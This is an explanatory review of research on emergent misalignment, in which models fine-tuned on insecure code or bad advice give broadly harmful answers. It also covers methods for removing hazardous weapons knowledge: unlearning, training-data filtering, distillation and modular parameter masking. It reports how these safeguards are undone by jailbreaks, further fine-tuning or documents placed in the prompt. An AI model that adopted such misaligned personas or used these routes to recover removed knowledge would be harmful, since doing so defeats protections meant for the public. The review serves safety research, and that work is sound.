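In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples of insecure computer code. The resulting model sometimes gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence as a way to make money quickly. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. The effect largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course, so the code alone could not explain the change, and the apparent intention behind it seemed to matter.

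The effect is hard to measure. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) found that the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on eight selected questions but only 6 per cent on a broader set of 48. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 harmful datasets and measured eight kinds of misconduct separately, including deception, discrimination and abuse. They found that models with nearly the same overall rate could misbehave in very different ways. Models fine-tuned on good answers to the same prompts showed almost no such effect, so the differences came from the harmful answers, not from fine-tuning in general.

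In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed at first to undo the misalignment almost immediately, but this depended largely on differences in answer length. After the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again.

A model fine-tuned on bad financial advice could learn to give bad advice only about money, or about everything. Both rules fit the training data equally well, because the data contain only questions about money, so it is not obvious why the model should learn the general one. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Soligo and colleagues (2026) found the general rule much easier to reach, by measures of efficiency and stability. A plausible reason is that the narrow rule also requires the model to learn when not to give bad advice.

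Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues searched for a narrow solution by varying how the size of the training steps changed over time. None of their runs learned the bad financial advice equally well while staying clearly better aligned on other subjects. They tried this with only one model and one dataset, so they may have missed a narrow solution.

Orgad and colleagues offer evidence that it does. They looked for weights involved in emergent misalignment, using answers from models fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports advice. They pruned these weights from the original model and then fine-tuned it on the same bad advice. The pruned models still learned to give the bad advice but misbehaved less on other subjects. Pruning weights chosen with one kind of advice often also reduced the spread of misbehaviour from another kind. In one case, however, pruning made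 a model considerably worse at coding.

Nadaf got a different result with the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Before any harmful training, he looked for directions in the model's internal representations that distinguish a reckless speaker from a cautious one, then removed them throughout fine-tuning. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero, while removing the same number of random directions changed nothing. But the model no longer learned the narrow bad behaviour either. Removing whole directions, rather than zeroing individual weights as Orgad and colleagues did, may be too coarse because it affects every calculation that uses those directions.

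Nadaf's experiment supports a popular explanation that harmful training strengthens a persona the model learned in pretraining. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, traced features of such personas to web documents about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on artificial request-and-answer pairs based on the same content did. Training on text about villains is apparently less likely to change a model's conduct than training on a villain's answers. This is evidence against the idea that developers would have to remove villains from the training data to get a well-behaved model.

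In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute the persona explanation. They found that fine-tuned models misbehaved most on prompts that the original model had represented similarly to the harmful training data. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between a prompt's distance from that data and misbehaviour averaged −0.73, where −1 would mean that misbehaviour always fell as distance increased. A model prompted to play an evil character showed no such pattern. Changing the format of the training data while keeping its content reduced misalignment by about half on average.

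They also found no single misalignment direction shared by all the models. The directions for bad medical and bad financial advice were similar, with a cosine of 0.77, but those for bad medical advice and insecure code were almost at right angles. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice made it more misaligned. An edit that reduces harmful behaviour after one kind of training can therefore increase it after another.

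Emergent misalignment shows that different kinds of harmful conduct can be entangled, but not that harmful conduct is entangled with competence, because a model can become broadly misaligned without becoming more capable. Not all kinds of harmful conduct depend on the same weights. An earlier version of the pruning study, *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism*, argued that the concentration of harmful abilities in few weights explained emergent misalignment. In the newer version, pruning the weights for answering harmful requests reduced emergent misalignment only occasionally. A developer who has made a model unable to comply with harmful requests would still have to test whether it gives harmful advice to people who didn't ask for it.

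## Removing hazardous knowledge after training, and leaving it out beforehand

Pruning made models much worse at giving harmful answers but left most of the underlying facts in place. Pruning is therefore not enough for hazardous know-how, where the facts themselves are dangerous. Developers can try to remove the facts from a finished model by unlearning, or filter them out of the training data. Unlearning usually takes far less compute, since filtering means training a model from scratch.

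### A test for hazardous knowledge

Researchers need to measure what a model knows about weapons, but a public test made of real weapon instructions would help people who want to misuse them. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) to avoid this problem. Its multiple-choice questions cover knowledge that leads up to the dangerous material, borders on it or is a component of it. At least two experts checked each question, and the set cost more than $200,000 to develop. The original version had 4,157 questions. The version described in *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) has about 1,270 on biology, 1,990 on computer security and 408 on chemistry.

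Each question has four possible answers, so guessing gives a score of about 25 per cent. If a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest, its expected score s is

s = k + (1 − k)/4

which means that k = (s − 0.25)/0.75. On this simple account, a model that scores 65.5 per cent knows about 54 per cent of the answers, and one that scores 29.3 per cent knows about 6 per cent.

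Some evidence suggests that WMDP is a reasonable proxy for hazardous knowledge. Reviewers removed 122 biology questions from the set as too sensitive to publish. Two models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning. Li, Pan and colleagues think a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help make a weapon. A high score doesn't show that a model could help, because making a weapon requires combining many facts in the right order.

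Many of the biology questions are also easy to guess, which was a problem for *Deep Ignorance*, a study of data filtering by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026). They found that always choosing the longest answer gives a score of 46 per cent. Three language models that saw only the answer choices scored between 50 and 55 per cent, and all three were right on 405 of the 1,273 questions.

They therefore used two harder versions of the test. The first keeps only the other 868 questions. The second is a completion test, in which the model is never shown the four answers together. The researchers calculate the probability the model assigns to each answer on its own and count the most probable one as its choice.

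### How RMU works

The best-known method of unlearning hazardous knowledge is Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, or RMU. The developer needs a collection of text about the hazardous subject, called the forget set, and a collection of ordinary text, called the retain set. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, describe a loss with two parts. Written out with the usual constants, it is

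loss = ‖h(x<sub>f</sub>) − c·u‖² + α‖h(x<sub>r</sub>) − h<sub>0</sub>(x<sub>r</sub>)‖²

The passages x<sub>f</sub> and x<sub>r</sub> come from the forget set and the retain set, respectively. The function h gives a passage's representation at a chosen layer of the model during unlearning, and h<sub>0</sub> gives its representation in the original model. The vector u is a random direction, c sets how far the target lies along u, and α weights the second term. The double bars with the small 2 stand for squared distance.

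Suppose a representation had only two numbers. The original model represents a passage about pathogens as (3, 1), and the random target is (0, 5). The squared distance is 9 + 16 = 25, and training changes the weights to shrink it. A passage about football adds nothing to the loss at first, because its representation hasn't moved. If the new weights start to move it, the second part of the loss grows, and training pushes the representation back. Later layers learned to work with (3, 1) when the text was about pathogens, but they now receive something close to (0, 5). This carries no information about pathogens, so the model's answers on the subject become useless.

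The original WMDP paper used an earlier form of the method, called CUT, with a more deliberately chosen target. The researchers gave the model one prompt describing it as a novice in a subject such as penetration testing, and another describing it as an expert. They subtracted the expert representation from the novice one and moved the forget set's representations in the resulting direction. They changed the weights of only three neighbouring layers.

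The table shows CUT's effect on two open-weight models. MMLU is a general knowledge test covering 57 subjects. Guessing gives a score of 25 per cent on all three tests.

| Test, before → after unlearning | Zephyr, 7 billion parameters | Yi, 34 billion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| WMDP biology | 65.5% → 29.3% | 76.3% → 30.9% |
| WMDP computer security | 42.9% → 24.9% | 45.8% → 29.2% |
| MMLU | 58.5% → 57.0% | 72.9% → 69.0% |

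CUT reduced Zephyr's accuracy on questions about hazardous knowledge to close to the level of guessing, and lowered its MMLU score by only 1.5 points. Three older unlearning methods removed much less of the hazardous biology knowledge and damaged general knowledge more.

But the MMLU average doesn't show how much the damage varied by subject. Zephyr kept its scores in college biology and computer science, but its scores in virology and computer security, the subjects closest to the forget set, dropped sharply. The retain set was Wikipedia text, which contains little virology, so the second part of the loss did almost nothing to protect that subject. The researchers had also collected retain sets of harmless biology and computing papers, but they didn't use them because CUT worked better when the retain set was clearly different from the forget set and the model couldn't relearn from it what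 it was supposed to forget. They didn't try to unlearn the chemistry material because they were unsure whether the benefit would outweigh the harm to general abilities.

### Hidden knowledge

Li, Pan and colleagues believed that CUT did more than hide knowledge. Linear classifiers trained on the unlearned models' internal representations picked the right answers only slightly more often than chance. An automated search for jailbreaks got hazardous answers from the original Yi model in fewer than 50 steps, but only gibberish from the unlearned one after 2,500 steps. However, the jailbreak test used only one question from each subject, and a linear classifier can miss knowledge that the weights still store but that doesn't appear in the representations.

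Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, proposed a stricter standard. Take a question whose answer nobody could work out, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Let Y be the answer, θ the trained weights and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. The information is gone only if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

I is mutual information, the quantity that earlier gave the smallest possible loss from a deletion. The condition means that, apart from the randomness of training, the weights after unlearning would be the same if the World Health Organization had been founded in the other year.

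Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger tested it indirectly. They applied unlearning to a set of facts, such as the years of unrelated events, then retrained the model on four-fifths of them and tested it on the rest. Knowing some of these facts doesn't help in guessing the others, so any improvement on the facts left out of retraining must come from knowledge that had survived in the weights.

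Most of the knowledge targeted for unlearning survived when Deeb and Roger tested RMU and two other methods, mainly on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They limited the strength of each method so that accuracy on knowledge meant to be kept fell by no more than 5 per cent. After retraining, the unlearned models reached at least 88 per cent of the original model's accuracy on facts learned in pretraining. This figure includes lucky guesses, so it slightly overstates the share of knowledge recovered. For example, if the original model scored 60 per cent on a four-choice test, where chance is 25 per cent, and the unlearned model scored 53, the unlearned model would still have 28 of the original's 35 points above chance, or 80 per cent.

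RMU did not always suppress hazardous information either. Deeb and Roger cite earlier work in which people extracted it from RMU models with hand-written jailbreaks, even though the models had withstood many automated ones.

They also found that unlearning may look more durable when researchers first teach a model the facts by fine-tuning. Tests with invented facts may therefore overstate how well unlearning works on what a model learned in pretraining, although they let researchers know exactly what the model was taught.

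### Copying an unlearned model into a fresh one

Lee and colleagues showed that even perfect behaviour after unlearning doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. They trained one small language model (100 million parameters) on equal amounts of English and Korean text, and another on the English text alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's output probabilities on both languages, until the two agreed almost perfectly.

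When the researchers then trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. A randomly initialised model trained to imitate the English-only model learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. All three had given nearly the same outputs, so the difference must have come from what was left in the weights. The same thing happened with arithmetic, where models were supposed to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

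Distillation trains one model to imitate another's outputs, and companies already use it to make smaller, cheaper models. Lee and colleagues used it to complete unlearning. They applied RMU or one of two other methods to a model, then distilled the result into a fresh model with random weights. The fresh model is trained only on the unlearned model's outputs, so it can learn the abilities that appear in them but not knowledge that stays hidden in the weights. Retraining the fresh model to recover the removed knowledge was considerably harder than retraining the unlearned model, and in some cases it relearned about as slowly as a model trained on filtered data.

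How durable the result of distillation is depends on how well the original unlearning worked. In the arithmetic experiment, RMU left the model with 62 per cent accuracy on addition and subtraction and 6.8 per cent on multiplication and division. Another method, which trains a model to spread its probability evenly over all possible next tokens on the material to be forgotten, left it with 80 and 1.3 per cent. Distillation after RMU gave a less durable result, presumably because the RMU model's outputs still reflected some of the unwanted ability.

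Training a fresh model is expensive, so the researchers also tried damaging the unlearned model instead of replacing it. They mixed its weights with random noise,

θ<sub>new</sub> = (1 − α)θ<sub>unlearned</sub> + αβN

and then repaired the damaged model by distillation. N is the noise and β is its scale. With α at zero, nothing changes. With α and β both at 1, the old weights disappear completely and the method becomes ordinary distillation into a fresh model. Higher values of α made the unwanted ability harder to relearn but required more training to repair the rest. At its strongest setting, the method was as durable as perfect filtering and used 60 to 80 per cent of the computing power. It also needed labels for only 0.01 per cent of the training data, whereas filtering needs a decision about every document.

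But Korean and English are easier to separate than dangerous and harmless virology. Lee and colleagues tested the method on WMDP with Gemma-2-2B, an existing model with about 2 billion parameters. The method slowed relearning in biology and computer security, but it reduced the MMLU score by about 4.9 per cent on average, and other methods balanced durability and general knowledge about as well. They blame the short repair phase, which used 0.015 per cent as much text as Gemma's original training. That is plausible, but they didn't run a longer repair to confirm it.

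### Training without the hazardous material

Lee and colleagues, like Deeb and Roger, considered it impractical to filter the huge datasets used in pretraining. *Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien and colleagues, is the strongest evidence against this. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters and on 550 billion tokens of text. They changed only the data, so they could attribute differences between the models to filtering.

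The filter had two stages:

- A program looked for 6,178 terms, such as the names of viruses and laboratory techniques, which another language model had extracted from biology papers that the makers of WMDP had labelled as relevant. A document with fewer than two of these terms stayed in the training data without further checks. About 92 per cent of the pretraining documents passed in this way.
- A small language model, trained on almost 200,000 labelled documents, read the rest and estimated whether each contained knowledge of the kind WMDP tests. The researchers removed documents that scored above a low threshold.

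The full procedure took about a day and a half on 80 processors and added less than 1 per cent to the computation used for training. It added so little mainly because the classifier didn't have to process most of the text, thanks to a word search that took little computation.

Training also had two phases, the first on 500 billion tokens of web pages and the second on 50 billion tokens with a larger share of academic papers and instructions. For the stricter filter, the researchers used only the word search in both phases and removed every document it flagged. For the milder one, they used the classifier in the second phase to keep some of the flagged documents. The table gives the scores O'Brien and colleagues report.

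| Test | Unfiltered | Stricter filter | Milder filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WMDP biology, questions that are harder to guess | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| WMDP biology, completion test | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of MMLU and three other general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

On the completion test, both filtered models did about as well as guessing. On the multiple-choice questions, the unfiltered model scored 18 points above guessing, and the model with the milder filter still had half of that advantage. The filtered models may still have some of the knowledge, or the remaining questions may still contain clues to the answers.

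Unfamiliarity with the test format probably doesn't explain the filtered models' low scores. When the researchers trained the unfiltered model and the more mildly filtered model on nearly 100,000 additional harmless multiple-choice questions, both improved by about 2 points on WMDP and the gap between them barely changed.

Filtering reduced general knowledge very little. The milder filter's higher average comes almost entirely from LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. That score is unstable, since the extra multiple-choice training alone raised it by 8 to 10 points in both models. Without LAMBADA, the averages would be 59.0 per cent for the unfiltered model, 59.2 with the milder filter and 58.3 with the stricter one.

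This is good evidence that developers can leave a hazardous subject out of a model without making it worse at most other things, but weaker evidence about neighbouring subjects. The researchers tested harmless biology with questions from high school and college courses, and the loss was minor. They excluded virology and medical genetics from this test because those subjects overlap so much with WMDP. Those are the subjects a vaccine researcher would most want the model to know, and CUT had done some of its worst damage in virology.

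The unfiltered model also had little hazardous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once it reached about 50 per cent on the full WMDP biology test, and they acknowledge that other open models of similar size are more capable. These results don't show whether the same filter would work as well on a model that scores 76 per cent, as Yi did before unlearning.

### Further training and borrowed documents

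Filtering was more durable than the other safeguards in the study. To test this, the researchers trained the models further on the papers the WMDP questions came from, for up to 10,000 steps (adjustments of the weights) and about 300 million tokens. For comparison, they also tested unfiltered models with circuit breaking, a form of post-training that scrambles a model's internal representations when it processes hazardous text.

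Circuit breaking failed early in this test, and it failed even when the researchers fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text. A customer with no interest in biology could therefore remove the safeguard by accident. The filtered models gained no hazardous knowledge from Wikipedia. They gained some from the biology papers, but after 10,000 steps they still scored below the unfiltered model. O'Brien and colleagues say that filtering resisted more than ten times as much further training as the best post-training safeguards did.

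In a blog post also called *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI, the research group that led the work with the UK AI Security Institute, describes this as resistance rather than robustness, because it doesn't expect filtering to withstand unlimited further training on good data. This fits the definition of absence, which allows for relearning through long training. But 10,000 steps may not be long enough to matter, since anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more at little extra cost. O'Brien and colleagues think the shortage of good training documents will be a bigger obstacle, and point to the $200,000 spent on WMDP, but they admit that nobody knows how much data a real attacker would need.

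Direct changes to the models' internal representations gave a less clear result. They raised the filtered models' multiple-choice scores a good deal but not their scores on the completion test. The researchers suspect the changes mainly helped the models guess from the wording of the answers. If so, the higher scores don't mean the models had the knowledge all along.

The filtered models could still use hazardous information when it was in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. Without the abstracts, a filtered model scored close to chance. When the prompt included the right abstract, it did nearly as well as the unfiltered model. It had learned to read scientific English and draw simple conclusions from it, which the filtering was not meant to prevent.

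Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models stopped them from using the abstracts. But further training removed that protection too, and no model in the study withstood both further training and an abstract in the prompt. A filtered open-weight model can therefore lack hazardous knowledge and still help someone who has the right documents.

O'Brien and colleagues argued that such help would be limited, because a person who can find the documents can also read them. This argument is reasonable for a model that answers simple questions about an abstract, but less convincing for one that can read hundreds of papers, explain them to a beginner and find the mistakes in a plan.

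They also tried to strengthen the filter by teaching the models false biology. They had another language model rewrite the WMDP papers with incorrect information and mixed the results into the final phase of training. This slightly slowed later relearning but often raised the filtered models' WMDP scores. The researchers suggest that text that resembled biology made the models better at guessing, which is another reason to treat small differences on WMDP with caution.

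Filtering training data seems to work better for keeping facts out of a model than for preventing harmful conduct. Removing toxic text does not consistently make a model harder to fine-tune into harmful behaviour, and it can make toxicity harder to control, as the experiments with 4chan posts suggested. O'Brien and colleagues speculate that this is because describing a laboratory technique requires precise information found in only a small part of the training data, while being rude or agreeing to a harmful request requires no such information. Their explanation fits the results of both kinds of experiment.

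### Anthropic's filter, a genome model and an image generator

Anthropic reported a similar experiment in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025). Its researchers used a classifier to find text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and trained models from scratch without it. Accuracy on a test of hazardous knowledge fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent, with guessing at 25 per cent, while results on ordinary tests barely changed. Filtering therefore removed about a third of the model's advantage over guessing. This supports the claim that hazardous knowledge can be removed with little loss of other abilities, but most of the measured knowledge remained, so the experiment provides little evidence about how much ability would be lost if all of it were removed.

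Evo 2 predicts DNA sequences the way a language model predicts words. Its training data left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi (Brixi and colleagues, 2025, *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*). Genome databases record which organism each sequence comes from, so this filter required no judgement about the purpose of a text. The model predicts sequences from the omitted viruses poorly but works well on DNA from bacteria, plants and people.

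The omission therefore did little to reduce Evo 2's usefulness for most of biology, but it made the model much less useful for research on human viruses. Someone who wants to know how a mutation affects a vaccine target, for example, gets little help from it. The omission was also reversible. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black et al., 2025) found that further training on viral genomes improved the model's predictions even for human viruses that were not in the new data.

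Image generators are the usual example of filtering that makes a model worse, although the unwanted output is a depiction rather than know-how. Stability AI removed sexual images from the training data of Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in 2022, and users soon complained that it drew people badly. A natural explanation is that a model needs to see naked bodies to learn anatomy. If that were the whole explanation, a better filter wouldn't help, because any filter that removed nudity would also remove the information the model needs to draw people well.

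The company gave a different explanation when it released version 2.1. It said its filter had been so cautious that it greatly reduced the number of people in the data. The company then loosened the filter, while still excluding adult content, and trained the model further. Users complained about distorted bodies again when Stable Diffusion 3 Medium appeared in 2024, and many blamed filtering, but they had no version trained on unfiltered data for comparison. These reports are good evidence that a careless filter makes a model worse, but we can't learn from them how much worse a model would get if the filter removed only nudity.

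### What filtering costs

Every filter makes mistakes. O'Brien and colleagues tested their word search on about 30,000 labelled documents, of which just over a third were relevant to WMDP. It caught 98 per cent of the relevant ones, but 56 per cent of the documents it flagged were harmless. Its search terms include "inactivated vaccine", "immunosuppressive therapies" and "bioinformatics", and an article about vaccinating transplant patients could easily contain two of them.

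The share of mistakes was probably higher in the real training data, where relevant documents are rarer. The word search flagged about 35 million of roughly 410 million pretraining documents, or 8.42 per cent. Removing only the documents that the classifier rated at least 50 per cent likely to be relevant would have removed 0.94 per cent. If the classifier was right, about eight in nine of the documents the word search removed were harmless.

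EleutherAI was surprised that losing so much harmless text did so little damage, and concluded that developers should worry more about filtering too little than too much. The benchmark scores support this for general knowledge, but not for rare subjects close to the hazardous one, because a general test has few questions about them and the filter removes far more of their text. A better classifier would keep more of this text, but it could not settle what to do with a paper that is useful for both vaccines and weapons, because keeping the paper leaves in hazardous knowledge and removing it takes out knowledge useful for vaccines.

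Mistakes are also expensive to correct when they require a new training run. O'Brien and colleagues did all their pretraining runs under a computing contract worth $476,000, and the largest commercial models cost far more to train.

Filtering also makes it harder to serve legitimate users who need the hazardous knowledge. After unlearning, the developer still has the original model. Li, Pan and colleagues suggested offering it to approved users, such as virologists and security professionals, and giving everyone else the unlearned one. A developer who filters the training data would have to train a second model on unfiltered data to do the same.

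EleutherAI suggests using the models' ability to learn from documents in the prompt. A company could keep dual-use papers in a separate database and let the model consult it only when a vetted researcher is asking. The experiment with abstracts suggests that this would recover most, but not quite all, of the lost ability on simple questions. Harder work, which the experiment didn't test, may depend on having learned a subject thoroughly. This also requires the company to keep the model on its own servers, because anyone who has the weights can supply the papers themselves.

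## Confining hazardous knowledge to parts that can be removed

Filtering needs a separate training run for every version of a model, so a developer who wants one version for the public and others for vetted virologists, security researchers and nuclear engineers needs four runs. Several research groups have tried to get all these versions from a single run. They train the model on all the data but steer what it learns about a hazardous subject into a small group of parameters. Deleting that group should leave roughly the model that filtering would have produced, and keeping it gives the version for vetted users. The harmful output is again usable hazardous know-how, and the aim is for the public version not to contain it.

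### Early designs

The simplest arrangement gives each subject its own part of the network. DEMix, which Gururangan and colleagues introduced in 2021, has one expert for each domain of text, and each document uses and trains only its domain's expert. Deleting an expert removes the knowledge stored only in it. But DEMix has no large shared expert that learns from everything, so each expert has to learn basic language from its own documents. Hazardous subjects have few documents, so this works badly for them. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tried DEMix on children's stories with four small topics set apart. It predicted stories on those topics only as well as an ordinary model does after 18 per cent of its training.

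Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues proposed in 2024, keeps most of the network shared and uses labels on the training text to determine which parameters each example may change. The 2024 version blocked gradients at some of the network's intermediate results. This also changed the gradients reaching other parameters, which disrupted training, and hazardous text could still alter some parameters that the developer meant to keep. When a later team used this version to remove biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, the finished model was about as good as a model trained on filtered data was a fifth of the way through its training.

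### Selective gradient masking

The later team, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), corrected both faults in *Beyond Data Filtering* with a version they call selective gradient masking, or SGTM. They reserve a few parameters in every block of the network for the hazardous subject. In each block of the Wikipedia model, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads, which pass information between words, and 64 of the 4,096 units that process each word's representation. They divide the training text into three groups and apply a different rule to each.

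| Training text | Parameters that make the prediction | Parameters that learn from it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labelled hazardous | All | Only the reserved ones |
| Labelled harmless | All except the reserved ones | All except the reserved ones |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

Suppose a hazardous document produces a gradient of 0.4 for a reserved parameter and −0.3 for an ordinary one. The training program keeps the 0.4 and replaces the −0.3 with zero, so the document changes only the reserved parameter. After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero. The rule for harmless text prepares the network for this deletion by training the ordinary parameters to predict without the reserved ones.

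The Wikipedia model had 254 million parameters, and biology made up 3.7 per cent of its training text. The labels came from Wikipedia's own topic classifier and included its errors. Shilov and colleagues compared SGTM with a weak filter, which removed only the biology articles, and a strict one, which also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science. They converted each model's loss into a compute penalty, the share of its training computation that an unfiltered model could skip and still reach the same loss. A good method should produce a high penalty on biology and a low one on everything else.

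| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and earth science | General knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The filtered models have negative penalties for general knowledge because they were trained on more text about other subjects in place of the biology articles. SGTM trains on the biology articles too, so it gets no such benefit, and its masking slows general learning by about 5 per cent (6 per cent elsewhere in the paper).

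Shilov and colleagues argue that SGTM offers the best trade-off, since at any given loss on the neighbouring subjects it had the highest loss on biology. This is partly because medical articles contain some biology. The strict filter removes those articles, while SGTM learned some of their medicine and less of their biology than the weak filter did. But the comparison between the finished models is less favourable to SGTM. Its penalty on biology was 99 per cent, against 95 for the weak filter, and its penalty on the neighbouring subjects was 38 per cent, against 7. The small reduction in general knowledge does not reflect this larger penalty on the neighbouring subjects.

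SGTM's removal of biology withstood retraining about as well as filtering did. When the researchers trained the models further on a mixture that was half biology, a model treated with RMU, the unlearning method that scrambles representations, returned to the unfiltered model's biology loss after 50 steps. The weakly filtered model took 325 steps, and the strictly filtered model and SGTM took 350. A model might also relearn slowly because it is worse in general, so the researchers repeated the test with filtered models stopped early, at about SGTM's level of general knowledge. SGTM then relearned biology about as fast as the weakly filtered model. Its loss fell faster at the start, which suggests that some of the biology had been removed only superficially.

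SGTM was less successful at producing a second model for vetted users. Even before the reserved parameters were deleted, the model had a biology penalty of 85 per cent, so vetted biologists would have received a model that was very poor at biology. The strict masking had kept most of the network from learning the subject. When the researchers enlarged the reserved group and let biology text change some of the shared parameters too, the penalty before deletion dropped to 30 per cent. After deletion it was 88 per cent, somewhat less than filtering achieved. A network seems to need its shared parameters to learn a subject well, and what those parameters learn remains after the reserved ones are deleted.

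### Missing labels and absorption

When a filter's classifier misses a hazardous document, the model learns from it like any other. SGTM gives some protection against this. To measure it, Shilov and colleagues trained models of up to 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish. They treated Spanish as the subject to remove and deliberately left some of the Spanish stories unlabelled.

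They defined leakage by comparison with ordinary training. In one run, 20 per cent of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model that had read 965,000 tokens of it. The leakage is

965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.007

so less than 1 per cent of the unlabelled Spanish had any lasting effect. For filtering, leakage is always 1 by this definition. It stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 in the largest model with up to 40 per cent of the Spanish unlabelled, and smaller models leaked more. SGTM had a slightly higher loss on English than filtering did, and a filter that caught every Spanish story needed no such protection.

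Cloud and colleagues had proposed an explanation they called absorption. Early in training, the labelled Spanish stories turn the reserved parameters into the part of the network that handles Spanish. The network then relies heavily on those parameters when it predicts an unlabelled Spanish story, so most of the correction for a wrong prediction goes to them as well, although no rule sends it there. This makes them better at Spanish, and the network relies on them even more for the next unlabelled story.

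Shilov and colleagues tested the idea by switching off the masking in a trained model and measuring the size of each story's gradient relative to the size of the parameters. Spanish stories mainly changed the reserved parameters and English stories mainly changed the others, as absorption predicts. But the ordinary parameters received updates of nearly the same size from both languages. If only the size of the updates mattered, much more Spanish should have leaked into them, so the researchers suspect that the direction matters too.

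Absorption can only help with documents that resemble the labelled ones. In the bilingual experiment, the unlabelled stories did resemble them, because the missing labels were a random sample and the Spanish children's stories were much alike. A real classifier is more likely to miss unusual documents, such as a protocol written in slang or buried in a long forum thread, and these may not activate the reserved parameters as strongly. The Wikipedia experiment is better evidence because it used a real classifier, although encyclopedia articles are more uniform than web pages.

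### Switched modules

Roland and colleagues developed a design called gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM, which handles several subjects at once. Each layer that processes the words' representations has a large core and a few small modules, one per subject. The layer adds up the outputs of the parts that are switched on:

h<sub>out</sub> = m<sub>1</sub>E<sub>1</sub>(h<sub>in</sub>) + m<sub>2</sub>E<sub>2</sub>(h<sub>in</sub>) + … + m<sub>N</sub>E<sub>N</sub>(h<sub>in</sub>)

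Here h<sub>in</sub> is the representation entering the layer, E<sub>1</sub> is the core, the other E's are the modules, and each m is 1 for on or 0 for off. The core is always on. If the core's output for some word is (2, 1) and the virology module's is (0.5, −1), the layer passes on (2.5, 0) with the module on and (2, 1) with it off. Whoever runs GRAM sets the switches for a whole deployment, whereas a mixture-of-experts model has a router that picks parts for each word. Four modules allow 16 combinations.

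During training, the label of each batch of text determines what happens:

- For a batch from one of the special subjects, the core and the matching module are both on. The module always learns from the batch. The core, along with everything else the subjects share, learns from it only some of the time, with a probability that the developer chooses.
- For a batch of general text, the core is on and learns. Occasionally the program also switches on a random module, so that the core gets used to working with modules present as well as absent.

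The first rule is looser than SGTM's. In the main experiment, each virology batch had a 0.5 probability of also training the core. Roland and colleagues allow this because a core that has learned some virology gives the module more to build on.

### The compute ratio

Losses on different subjects are hard to compare, since code is easier to predict than virology papers, and reducing a loss from 3 to 2 takes far more training than reducing it from 10 to 9. Roland and colleagues therefore translate each loss into training time. They record how an ordinary model's loss on a subject falls during training on all the data. The compute ratio of another model is then

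CR = (step at which the ordinary model reached the other model's loss) / (step at which it reached its own final loss)

Suppose the ordinary model's virology loss falls to 2.4 at step 4,000 and to 2.0 by the end of training at step 10,000. If GRAM has a virology loss of 2.4 with its virology module off, its compute ratio for virology is 4,000/10,000, or 0.4. A ratio of 1 means the two models are equally good at the subject. Ideally, the ratio would be at least 1 for subjects a user is allowed to access and 0 for those removed.

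Even perfect filtering leaves the ratio far above 0. Roland and colleagues first tested GRAM with 26 million parameters on two million short children's stories in 48 topics, four of which had modules. Filtered models, which had never seen the removed topic, still had an average ratio of 0.78 on it, because predicting a story about aliens mostly requires knowing how children's stories go. GRAM's average on removed topics was 0.77. On the module topics that were kept, GRAM scored 0.95 and filtering 0.96. On the 44 topics without modules, GRAM scored 0.94 and filtering 0.96.

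The models' stories give a better idea of what disappeared. In one prompt, a boy called Samuel woke before dawn to a strange whirring sound outside. The ordinary model continued with a spaceship landing in his backyard, and GRAM wrote roughly the same thing with its alien module on. With the module off, GRAM wrote a story that still made sense but had no aliens, in which Samuel saw tiny robots working in the fields.

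The researchers also used the children's stories to vary how often special batches train the core. When these batches never trained it, the ratio on removed topics was 0.69, but the core scored only 0.90 and the kept topics 0.88. When they always trained it, the core rose to 0.97 and the kept topics to 1.04, but the ratio on removed topics also rose, to 0.89. A little further training on a removed topic then raised that ratio to 0.97, so almost none of the removal lasted. The developer can choose a setting between these extremes but can't combine the lowest ratio on removed topics with the highest scores elsewhere. This is the pattern of partial entanglement, though the damage to the core and the kept topics is moderate.

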